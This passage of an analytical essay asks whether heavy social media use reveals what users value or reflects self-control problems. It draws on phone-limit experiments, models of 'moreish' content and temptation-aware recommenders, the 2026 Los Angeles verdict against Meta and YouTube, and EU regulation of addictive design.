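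Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People could often postpone their limits, so the limits may have removed only part of the temptation. Most of the study's alternative calculations give larger effects, and adjusting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the figure. A cautious reader could treat 16 per cent as what the researchers observed and 31 per cent as a plausible long-run estimate for these volunteers in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos became so popular.

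Participants also vary widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. In the first survey, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount.

### If the preference in the moment counts

The estimate depends on how the model defines self-control problems. Before a three-week period begins, a participant values *x* hours of use in that period at *u*(*x*). When the period arrives, she chooses as if those hours were worth

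*u*(*x*) + *γx*,

where *γ* is the $1.09 an hour. These two valuations describe a conflict between her plans and her conduct, but they don't imply that either is correct. Allcott and colleagues side with the plans when they call *γ* "temptation" and leave it out of their calculation of her welfare. The premise is the one that justified trusting a gambler's signature over her conduct at the machine.

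Allcott and colleagues calculate that the average participant would be better off without the last 24.3 minutes of her daily use. Compared with doing something else, her loss rises from almost nothing in the first of those minutes to a rate of $1.09 an hour in the last. It totals 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Across 254 million American users, they estimate the loss at about $20 billion a year.

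If her preference in the moment counts instead, the pull adds to the value of every minute. Her actual use is then exactly right, and a limit that removes 24.3 minutes costs her 22 cents a day. The 20 billion dollars becomes the yearly cost of putting everyone under such limits. She would still use the apps 31 per cent less without the pull, but this would no longer show that she uses them too much, and her mistake would be planning to use them so little.

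Intermediate views are possible too. If a share *k* of the pull counts towards her good, as in the calculation for player C, the limit benefits her by

22 × (1 − 2*k*)

cents a day. She gains from it if less than half of the pull counts and loses if more than half does. Minutes of screen time can't determine *k*, and neither can the $4.20 that participants would give up for the limits. That sum is close to the estimated loss of $4.62, which suggests that the model measures the conflict accurately. But people named their price in advance, so it only repeats the judgement of the planning self.

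Evidence from after the fact is more useful. People with limits reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly, and were more likely to think that their phones made their lives better. The effects on the survey measures were two to three times larger among people who had wanted to cut down at the start. Neither the payments nor the limits had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. These results give some support to trusting the plans, at least for people who complain about their own use, but they are weaker evidence than the testimony of gamblers who were glad to be kept out.

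A person can also wish for less social media without making a mistake. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues describe users who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay because everyone else is there. Such a user might say in a survey that she spends too much time on it, but she would have little reason to limit only her own use, because that would leave her out. The widespread use of limits is therefore better evidence of a self-control problem than complaints about screen time are.

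### Does unpredictability cause the pull?

Allcott and colleagues changed the price of using the apps and the means of restricting them, but not how often or how predictably a good post appeared, so the 31 per cent is not an estimate of the effect of variable rewards. A pull of $1.09 an hour could come from uncertainty about the next post, from boredom, or from having a phone always within reach. The lasting effect of the payments could also be unrelated to uncertainty, since friendships on an app fade when someone stops using it.

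Recent experiments on scrolling don't separate these causes. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), a message covered the screen after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, and the researchers measured how long people kept scrolling after dismissing it. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared such a reminder with gradual interruptions, such as spots that slowly cover the screen or friction that users feel through the phone. Because these methods make scrolling less convenient without changing the order or quality of the posts, they can show what helps people stop but not whether unpredictability had kept them scrolling.

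An experiment on the reward schedule itself would have to hold the rewards constant. For example, two groups could receive all their messages in three batches a day, one group at fixed hours and the other at random hours. If the second group checked their phones more often, unpredictability would be the likely cause, but the result would not show that the extra checking was a bias. To test for that, Allcott and colleagues suggest in the 2026 brief calling a feature "addictive" if people who use it would reject it when choosing in advance, and "engaging" if they would keep it. They say that research has yet to distinguish the two properly. Their test also assumes that advance choices are the better guide.

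One part of the original experiment may show how long the pull lasts. The researchers randomly varied how long people had to wait to extend a limit, from no delay to 20 minutes, and prevented some from extending it at all. If the pull fades quickly, a two-minute wait should be enough for someone to choose much as she would have in the morning. Allcott and colleagues are analysing these data in a separate study.

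### A platform that sees only how long people stay

A social media company rarely has an experiment like this to guide it. It mostly sees what people click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, asked what such a company would get wrong even if it cared only about its users' welfare.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The researchers call *p* the content's "moreishness", a word for snacks that are hard to stop eating. If the item doesn't appeal to system 1, "system 2", which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item there is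 a probability *q* that it still wants more. The time an item takes would be worth *W* to the user if she spent it elsewhere.

A session therefore has two parts. At first the user is getting something she wants, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but she stays until an item fails to hook her, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These give her nothing and cost her the time. If she visits at all, the average number of items is

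1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and her average net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so she wants 10 items and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish.

| Chance that an item hooks her (*p*) | Average items per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
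| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row she would view 19 items and end up 4 units worse off. She foresees this and stays away. The company would see her sessions grow steadily longer until she suddenly deleted her account, which would be puzzling if it had taken longer sessions as a sign that she was happier.

Longer sessions can also mean that she benefits more. If the company found content that never hooked her but held her real interest for 14 items instead of 10, her sessions would average 14 items and her benefit would rise to 7. Her sessions are just as long in the row where she gains only 1, so the company can't tell from the average which change it has made.

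Moreish content can be good for her in this model. Suppose that making items more moreish also makes them more valuable, so that *v* equals 1.5 + *p*. Her benefit then rises as sessions get longer, peaking at about 9.7 when *p* is 0.68 and sessions average 12 items. If the company makes items more moreish than that, sessions keep getting longer but her benefit falls, reaching zero when sessions are as long as possible, at about 24 items.

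Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than other available content only if it is more moreish or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less from each item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. People who watch the whole series waste their time, even though they have no self-control problem. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, choosing the most engaging content is nearly the best a company can do for its users.

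A company can learn more by looking beyond the length of sessions.

- It can ask people how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish.
- It can ask how long people had wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed.
- It can count visitors. Moreish content lengthens the sessions of those who come but drives away people with better things to do.
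- It can insert breaks. Someone who still wants more will carry on after a break, whereas someone who is only hooked may take the chance to leave.
- It can offer optional breaks and see whether more people adopt them as the content becomes more engaging.

Automatic playback has the opposite effect to a break, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Showing more suggestions on the screen also makes a user more likely to be hooked. If each thumbnail independently has a 20 per cent chance of hooking a user, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 67 per cent.

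Each of these inferences requires an assumption about people's minds. A break might also spoil the mood of someone enjoying herself, just as switching off the lights at the slot machine might spoil player A's evening. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions from design changes rest on the designer's intuition and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

They are equally open about their larger premise, which is that although a person in their model could be said to have two sets of preferences, they choose to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. In the row with 14 items, the four unwanted items each take one unit of her time. If system 1's enjoyment counted and were worth more than one unit per item, those four items would be the best part of her session.

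A user might try to retrain the algorithm by ignoring tempting posts until it stops showing them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models this as a game between the user and an algorithm that optimizes for engagement. Training the algorithm takes some effort now and benefits her later. If she looks far enough ahead, the value she loses (her "regret", in the technical sense) stays at a fixed amount however long she uses the platform. If she doesn't, she gives in to the tempting content and the loss can become large. People who have the most trouble resisting the feed are therefore likely to be the worst at retraining it.

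### Recommenders that discount impulsive use

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, designed a recommender system meant to do this for the user. Each item has two scores for each person, "enrichment", which is what the person gets from the item, and "temptation", which is its immediate appeal. The model assumes that people choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two. It also assumes that when people rate what they have watched, they give more weight to enrichment than they do when choosing, because they think more carefully when they rate something.

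Recommending the most enriching items would often fail. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and sent it back four months later, unwatched. The system therefore recommends the item that is expected to leave the person best off, given what she will actually choose, on or off the platform.

In one of their examples, a person's alternative is online gambling. The scores below are invented. In her choices, she gives enrichment a weight of one quarter and temptation a weight of three quarters.

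| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling | −2 | 7 | 4.75 |

If the system recommends only the lecture, she gambles. If it recommends only the science show, she watches it and gains 5. If it offers all three videos, she picks the cats and gains 1, so the longer list leaves her worse off than the science show alone. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that he goes back to studying.

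Anwar and colleagues tested this system without live users. In the first test, they simulated 1,000 people choosing among 250 items, and their method produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone. The second test used real ratings from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. These data don't record which films people saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They assumed that temptation doesn't influence ratings and estimated each film's temptation from the simulated choices. When they treated the estimates as the truth about a new set of simulated viewers, their method again produced more enrichment than the alternatives.

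This shows that the method works if the model describes people accurately. It doesn't show that real viewers would be better off, because the researchers measured success by the enrichment they had assumed ratings reveal. Someone may give a documentary five stars because she admires it, or because she likes to think of herself as someone who does, and still get more out of a comedy she gave three. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else, although the choice can change which films count as enriching.

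An experiment on Twitter by Milli and colleagues did involve real users. People felt fewer negative emotions and more satisfaction with political tweets chosen by their stated preferences than with those the platform chose for engagement. This is better evidence that clicks and considered preferences diverge, but like the scrolling experiments, it didn't test the effect of unpredictability.

### What a click counts for

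Some designers look for a better signal in users' behaviour. Anwar and colleagues mention work by Agarwal and colleagues that treats the probability that a person will return as a sign of long-term satisfaction. This improves on counting minutes, because people are usually away from the feed when they decide whether to come back. But some gamblers also return to the casino even though they wish they didn't. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on algorithmic filtering, cites Amartya Sen's argument in the 1970s for adding "introspection and discussion" to the evidence of choices.

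Suppose a system has to choose between two feeds for a woman. The first keeps her for 40 minutes, though she planned to spend only 20. The second keeps her for 25 minutes, all of them planned. The first feed is better for her if every minute counts equally, but the second is better if unplanned minutes count for nothing. The two are equally good if an unplanned minute counts for a quarter as much as a planned one. She would behave the same way whatever the right fraction was.

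A company that ranks feeds by total minutes has set the fraction at one. This rests on the same assumption as revealed preference, so it isn't neutral, even though it adds nothing to the data. Setting the fraction at zero assumes that nothing unplanned is worthwhile, so finding a wonderful concert recording by chance and watching to the end would count as a loss. It would also be unfair to the many people who are content with how much they use their phones.

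The company could let each user decide how much her unplanned minutes should count. That would respect the differences between people better than any single rule. But her answer might depend on when she gave it, so the company would still have to decide whether to ask her in the morning or halfway through a session.

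## The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube

The gambling and social media studies looked for mistakes by examining what players or users believed, enjoyed or planned. It might be easier to examine the product's designers. If a company built an app to keep people on it whether or not it benefited them, the hours they spend there seem a poor guide to what they want. In early 2026 a jury in Los Angeles heard weeks of evidence about how Meta and YouTube designed their apps.

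### The case of K.G.M.

The plaintiff, identified as K.G.M. in court papers and called Kaley by her lawyers, was 20 when the jury reached its verdict. She had sued four companies in 2023: Meta, which owns Instagram; Google, which owns YouTube; and TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she said that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, spent all day on social media, and got an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications. She said the apps contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

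Her lawyers objected to infinite scroll, which keeps a feed from ever ending, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. They also objected to notifications, the algorithms that recommend posts, and filters that beautify a user's face. The likes and notifications that gave Kaley a rush are variable rewards.

The jury saw internal Meta documents about recruiting and keeping young users. One, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

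More colourful messages come from a separate federal case brought by school districts and state attorneys general. AllHipHop's *Meta Execs Called Themselves 'Pushers' Getting Users Hooked, Lawsuit Reveals* describes the plaintiffs' November 2025 brief. The brief quotes a Meta researcher who called Instagram a drug and the staff "basically pushers", and Snapchat documents that listed infinite scroll and autoplay among "unhealthy gaming mechanics". A Meta spokesperson called the filing deliberately misleading. Plaintiffs pick the most damaging lines for a brief, so these quotations are better evidence that some employees were worried than of what the companies decided.

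Meta and YouTube denied causing Kaley's problems. They pointed to her family history, her learning disabilities and her difficulties at home and school, and argued that she had used the apps to cope with distress she already had. Meta stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, though one former therapist testified that what happened on the platforms could "make or break her mood". YouTube also argued that it is a streaming service, not social media. The defence questioned whether "social media addiction" is a valid scientific idea, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026).

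Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a version of the revealed-preference argument to the jury. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* quotes him as asking why people would keep using a product if they felt they weren't having a good experience. The cases of the sports bettors, the slot-machine player C and the people who set limits on their phones suggest several answers. His question is a fair challenge only to someone who already accepts that people generally stop doing what isn't good for them.

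### What the jury had to decide

Kaley made two claims against each company, negligence and negligent failure to warn. Meta had asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to dismiss both without a trial, but she refused in *Minute Order* (Kuhl, 2026).

The wording of the questions matters, because it limits what anyone can conclude from the answers. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) begins with three:

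1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Was Meta aware, or should it have been, that Instagram's design or operation endangered minors who used it in a foreseeable way, or was likely to?

Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contains the same questions about YouTube. A "substantial factor" need not be the only or main cause, so the jurors could accept much of what the defence said about Kaley's home life and still find for her.

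On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jurors answered yes, though not unanimously, to all seven questions on each form. They awarded 3 million dollars in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. They also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", which allowed them to add 3 million dollars in punitive damages, split the same way. Meta's share of the 6 million is 4.2 million dollars and YouTube's is 1.8 million.

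None of the three questions was about whether Kaley wanted to scroll. Negligence depends on whether a company acted as a reasonably careful company would have, and the harm in this case was injury to her mental health. A jury could find a trampoline negligently designed even if the children who broke their arms on it enjoyed using it. The failure-to-warn claim is closer to an accusation of bias, because a warning helps only people who don't already know about the danger. The sports bettors' case is similar, since they were mistaken about what betting cost them.

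The verdict also has less to do with unpredictable rewards than its publicity suggests. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a critical article from the think tank AEI, quotes the resulting jury instructions. Jurors could hold a company liable only for harm caused by features of its platform's design or operation, not for allowing other people's content on the platform or "recommending any third-party content" to Kaley.

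The main variable reward in a feed is the next post, which may be wonderful or dull. Choosing that post means recommending third-party content, so the jury largely could not consider this part of the reward schedule. Infinite scroll and autoplay, which the jury clearly could consider, work by removing the moments when a person might stop. They would probably prolong a session even if every post were equally good.

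### Appeals and settlements

During the trial, the defendants repeatedly objected that questions about design were straying into questions about content. In early June, Kuhl rejected their requests for a new trial. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and will present its arguments in later filings. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a week later. A higher court could still overturn the verdict.

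A much larger trial opened in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook minors, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports that an early estimate put the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion. Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, told the eight-member advisory jury that the states had taken statements and studies out of context. He agreed that some teenagers struggle to manage their time on the apps, and said Meta had made meaningful efforts to help them. Meta pointed to its privacy settings for teenagers and a timer that reminds them to close Instagram after an hour.

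Meta settled that case on 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict. The trial was in its second week, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified the day before. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, reported that the deal covered 47 states. Later reports put the total for states and territories at around $18 billion. According to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, $5 billion of this depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to change how its apps work for teenagers.

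Florida and New Mexico did not sign. New Mexico had won a $375 million jury verdict against Meta the day before Kaley's verdict, and the state's judgments over the safety of minors later reached $942 million. CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* reports that the New Mexico court also ordered Meta to introduce age verification and time limits.

In Los Angeles, the plaintiff in the next test case, R.K.C., settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped her remaining claims against Meta. Two more teenagers were due to go to trial together in November. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. K.G.M.'s case is therefore still the only Los Angeles test case that a jury has decided. A settlement does not establish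 what a company intended, and sources close to Meta said it had settled the November case for business reasons.

### The argument from design intent

But if a court had found everything the plaintiffs alleged about the companies' aims, one could argue from those aims to a claim about users roughly as follows.

1. The maker chose an unpredictable schedule of rewards in order to increase use.
2. It did so regardless of users' interests.
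3. Use that a maker has produced in this way is not evidence of what users value.
4. So the added use is not evidence of what users value.

The claim about why the maker chose the schedule is factual, and documents and testimony can support or refute it. The claim that the maker ignored users' interests in that decision is also factual, although checking it requires some idea of what those interests are. The third premise specifies which behaviour an observer should disregard when working out a person's reward function. It is therefore normative in the sense defined at the start, and internal company documents could not establish it.

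The evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looks. A company can want people to stay longer without wanting their rewards to be unpredictable. Feeds may be unpredictable mainly because nobody can reliably predict what a person will enjoy next, and a company that could fill a feed with only excellent posts would probably do so. The "tweens" document shows that Meta wanted younger users, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a variable schedule over a steady one because users would find it harder to leave. AllHipHop compares feeds to the variable-ratio schedules of slot machines, but the comparison is the article's own. Deliberate unpredictability is much easier to show in slot machines, because their makers have to program the odds.

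The jury's finding of malice, oppression or fraud is the part of the verdict most relevant to the second premise. In California, malice includes an intention to injure people, and also despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of their safety. But the finding doesn't specify which of the three applied. A company can also add a one-hour reminder because it cares about teenagers, because it fears lawsuits, or for both reasons.

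Even if all three premises are true, the argument does not establish that the added use is a bias. If a thermometer is broken, its reading of 30 degrees is no evidence that the room is hot, but the room may still be hot. Similarly, someone who accepts the argument should stop treating Kaley's hours on Instagram as evidence that she valued them, but would need other evidence to show that those hours were a mistake.

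### Novels, fishing and a well-meant app

The normative premise also applies to cases where most people would reject its conclusion. A thriller writer ends each chapter at a moment of danger so that readers will keep reading, and she may care only about her royalties. If her readers stay up until two, most people would still take this as a sign that they enjoyed the book. The same applies to a cook who salts and sweetens his dishes to bring diners back. Adam Smith observed that the butcher provides our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence, and nobody concludes from this that we don't want the dinner.

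Unlike a feed, a thriller ends, the reader pays for it once, and she is likely to recommend it to a friend the next morning. These are good reasons to treat the two differently, but they concern what happens to the reader and how she feels afterwards. They would be just as good if the thriller writer were far greedier than any technology executive.

Other variable rewards have no designer. An angler cannot tell when the next fish will bite, and before telephones, people waiting for a letter might go to the door several times a day. A man might spend every Sunday fishing, catch little, enjoy it less than he used to, and wish each Monday that he had spent the day with his children. His sister might spend her Sundays on a phone game and feel the same pull and the same regret. If design intent made her behaviour a bias, his could not be one, even though both lose their Sundays in the same way.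 Whatever is wrong with her behaviour must therefore also be present in his.

Good intentions don't make a reward schedule harmless either. Suppose a teacher builds a free app for learning Spanish and adds surprise badges because she believes they will help people keep practising. One user ends up tapping through easy exercises at midnight for the badges, learning nothing and sleeping badly. The second premise is false in his case, since the teacher had his interests in mind, but he finds it as hard to stop as he would in a casino.

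Some drug clinics, though, use variable rewards to help patients stop using drugs. A patient who passes a drug test draws slips from a bowl. Most slips are worth little or nothing, but a few win a large prize. Like a slot-machine maker, the clinic chose an unpredictable schedule to change people's behaviour. Most people find the bowl acceptable because the patient wants to give up the drug, so their judgement again depends on a fact about the patient.

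In short, a pull can be harmful without bad intent, and a selfish design can give people what they want.

### What intent is evidence of

The maker's aims are relevant because they explain how a product came to have its features. An observer can use that explanation to judge how far to trust the resulting behaviour.

In an invented example, two companies each test the same 100 changes to an app, and 40 of the changes lengthen use. The extra time is good for users in 24 of these cases but not in the other 16. The first company keeps all 40, so 60 per cent of the changes it keeps are good. The second company asks users a month later whether they would rather be without each change, and removes the ones that most people reject. Because its surveys are imperfect, it also removes 4 good changes and keeps 4 bad ones. That leaves 20 good changes and 4 bad ones, or 83 per cent good.

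Someone who knows only that a feature survived testing should therefore be more confident that it helps users if the second company made it. Evidence that a company behaved like the first one, such as an internal rule to launch whatever increases time spent, lowers that confidence from 83 to 60 per cent, though any given feature is still more likely to be good than bad.

The result is different if one counts minutes instead of features. Suppose that each bad change adds 10 minutes a day, each good one adds 3, and the effects simply add up. At the first company, the bad changes then account for 160 of the 232 added minutes, or 69 per cent. If the company kept only the ten most effective changes, all ten would be bad. A company that selects strongly for time spent will tend to keep whatever adds the most, and features that make it hard to stop may add a lot. This part of the argument from intent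 is sound, and it gives a reason to think that something other than benefit to users determined how long they stay.

But the answer depends at least as much on the original 40 changes as on the company's motives. If 36 of them had been good, 90 per cent of the features the careless company kept would have been good. To learn how many were good, somebody has to study users and decide what counts as good for them. The example stipulated how many were good, but in real cases that judgement would rest on premises like those already considered, such as trust in the plans of people who ask for limits on their phones.

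### Defining manipulation

Someone might try to avoid that step by calling such designs manipulative. If a company manipulated a user into scrolling, it seems to follow that the scrolling didn't serve her values.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a formal definition in an appendix to their paper on planners and reward functions. One case they have in mind is machine-learning systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the products. In their model, the person's situation includes a switch that somebody else controls. When it is off, she acts as she normally would. When it is on, she does whatever would maximise a reward function chosen by the person controlling the switch. The switch has no other effect.

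Suppose a 15-year-old called Nina stops using an old version of an app at 10 p.m. and goes to sleep, but scrolls until 2 a.m. with the new version. Three explanations of her behavior fit both facts.

- She is rational throughout. She values sleep when she has the old app and scrolling when she has the new one.
- The new app has taken over her planning, but by coincidence it makes her do exactly what she has come to value.
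- She values sleep throughout, and the new app has taken over her planning and makes her act against her values.

The only account that doesn't fit is the simplest one, that she is rational and always values sleep. It wrongly predicts that she will go to bed at ten with either version.

On Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, somebody "overrides" a person's reward function by putting her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret (in the technical sense), as measured by that same function. Suppose going to sleep is worth 10 to Nina, but she scrolls until two instead. If she prefers sleep throughout and values the scrolling at only 4, the new app leaves her 6 worse off, and its maker has overridden her reward function. If she has come to value scrolling on the new app at 12, she is 2 better off, and its maker has merely given her something she likes.

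So an observer must already know Nina's reward function before he can call the app manipulative. He can't then use the manipulation as evidence that she doesn't value scrolling, because he has already assumed that she doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition applies to a given planner and reward function, and they offer it to describe manipulation, not to discover what people want.

They favour the account on which Nina values sleep throughout because, they write, any reasonable starting assumption that matches our intuitions would make it very unlikely that a person's true values change with the switch. That is a normative assumption, and a convincing one for a switch that affects only her behaviour. A redesigned app is different, because it may also have better videos. If Nina's friends have all joined, she could have a good reason to value it more than the old one.

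The definition also has some odd consequences. Because it doesn't depend on the maker's intentions, the Spanish teacher overrides her midnight user, while a company that tries to hook people and fails overrides nobody. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that there is no natural default to compare with, so someone who could make a person perfectly rational and doesn't counts as overriding her. By the same logic, a machine that served an irrational person as well as possible would take control away from her. They say their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

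Philosophers have proposed definitions of manipulation that don't require knowing what a person values. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Michael Klenk calls manipulation "always careless" because a manipulator wants his influence to work and doesn't care whether it shows people good reasons to act. Klenk's idea closely matches the premise that a maker disregarded its users' interests, and internal documents could help to prove that premise. On these definitions, though, a person can be manipulated into something that is good for her, as when a friend tricks her into going to a party that she enjoys. A company that manipulated its users in one of these senses may well have wronged them, but that doesn't show that the users made a mistake.

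The circularity is not a problem if there is independent evidence of what Nina values. She might have asked her parents to take her phone away at ten, or said on a dozen calm afternoons that she wanted them to. The observer could then fairly call the new app manipulative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. But by then he has already judged her late nights without asking what the company intended.

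### The dispute over "addiction"

Lawyers and journalists usually describe these as addiction cases. If heavy social media use were an established addiction, that might seem to show that the extra hours are an error, whatever the maker intended.

Researchers disagree about whether compulsive social media use is an addiction. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, on the debate. Some researchers think compulsive use has enough in common with other addictions to justify a diagnosis for the purpose of treatment, citing loss of control, withdrawal-like symptoms, and continued use despite harm. Others reply that the evidence of real dependence is weak and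 inconsistent. They say that much of it relies on self-reports, that other teams haven't replicated the findings, and that many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they already had other problems.

Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously damages their lives. She thinks it is the wrong word for the vast majority of users, including children. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, cites her in an argument against the verdicts. But Nesi says that reserving the label for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable, because targeted claims about those cases have driven the legal action so far.

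Her position is compatible with the verdict, since Kaley may be one of the few. It is also compatible with the experiment in which ordinary adults used their phones less once they could set limits, because a modest problem of self-control isn't an addiction. It would be a mistake to treat the average user's extra half-hour as a mild case of what Kaley described.

Even a diagnosis wouldn't settle the question of value. Becker and Murphy accepted that people become addicted but argued that addicts could still be following a sensible plan. Nesi's criteria avoid this problem partly by including serious damage to a person's life, but a clinician has to judge how that life ought to go to recognise such damage. Almost everybody would make the same judgement about someone who has stopped sleeping and attending school.

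### Regulating the schedule

Regulators have sometimes acted against reward designs without deciding what users value. In the late 1980s, Nevada's regulators ruled against a design used in Universal's slot machines. According to the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll and other writers on gambling, the machine first determined at random whether a player had won. If she had lost, a second program selected which losing combination to show her, and it showed near-misses more often than chance would have. The state's rules now forbid a machine to make a second decision, after it has selected the outcome, that affects the result the player sees.

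The regulators allowed another method of producing near-misses. Many machines draw each result from a list much longer than the number of positions on the visible reel. Suppose a reel has 22 positions, including one jackpot symbol, and the list has 64 entries. The programmer assigns one entry to the jackpot symbol and five to each of the blank spaces on either side of it. The symbol then stops next to the winning line ten times as often as on it, compared with twice as often on a fair mechanical reel.

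Both methods make a loss look closer to a win than it was, presumably for the same reason. If the regulators had been judging design intent, they should have treated the two methods alike. They objected on grounds of accuracy, because the display misrepresented a result the machine had already drawn. They didn't have to decide whether near-misses make people play longer, and later experiments haven't settled that question.

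The European Union is now taking a broader approach through its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, told TikTok that its design appeared to violate the law, and in July it reached the same preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook. NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026) reports that Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros.

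*Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje. Skończy się bezmyślne przewijanie* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes the European Commission's reasoning. The Commission thinks that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations can together encourage compulsive use and weaken self-control. As warning signs, it pointed to how long minors use TikTok at night and how often people open the app. It found that the existing time limits are too easy to dismiss and that the parental controls demand too much time and knowledge from parents. Its suggested remedies for TikTok include switching off infinite scroll after a certain time and introducing more effective breaks, including at night.

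This approach doesn't depend on what the companies intended. A platform could break the law through carelessness, just as the well-meaning Spanish teacher could trap her user. But the Commission relies on a view of what is good for people. A 14-year-old being on TikTok at one in the morning is, by itself, only more behaviour. The Commission treats this as a warning sign because it assumes that children need sleep more than videos, an assumption few parents would object to.

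The Commission made a more contestable choice in its further preliminary findings about TikTok, issued on 6 November. Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026) reports its finding that pressing "Not interested" may fail to change what a person sees, because the algorithm prioritises how long she watches. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to "explicit preferences" and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos. TikTok called the findings fundamentally inaccurate. It can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue.

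Suppose a girl presses "Not interested" on a video about dieting and then watches the next three to the end. An algorithm based on viewing time uses the watching as the better evidence of what she wants, while the Commission would have it follow the button. The Commission's choice is easy to defend here, because ignoring the button could seriously harm her and following it would deprive her of very little. It is harder to defend for a man who happily watches videos of people restoring old tractors every evening, but presses "Not interested" on them because he thinks he ought to be reading the news.
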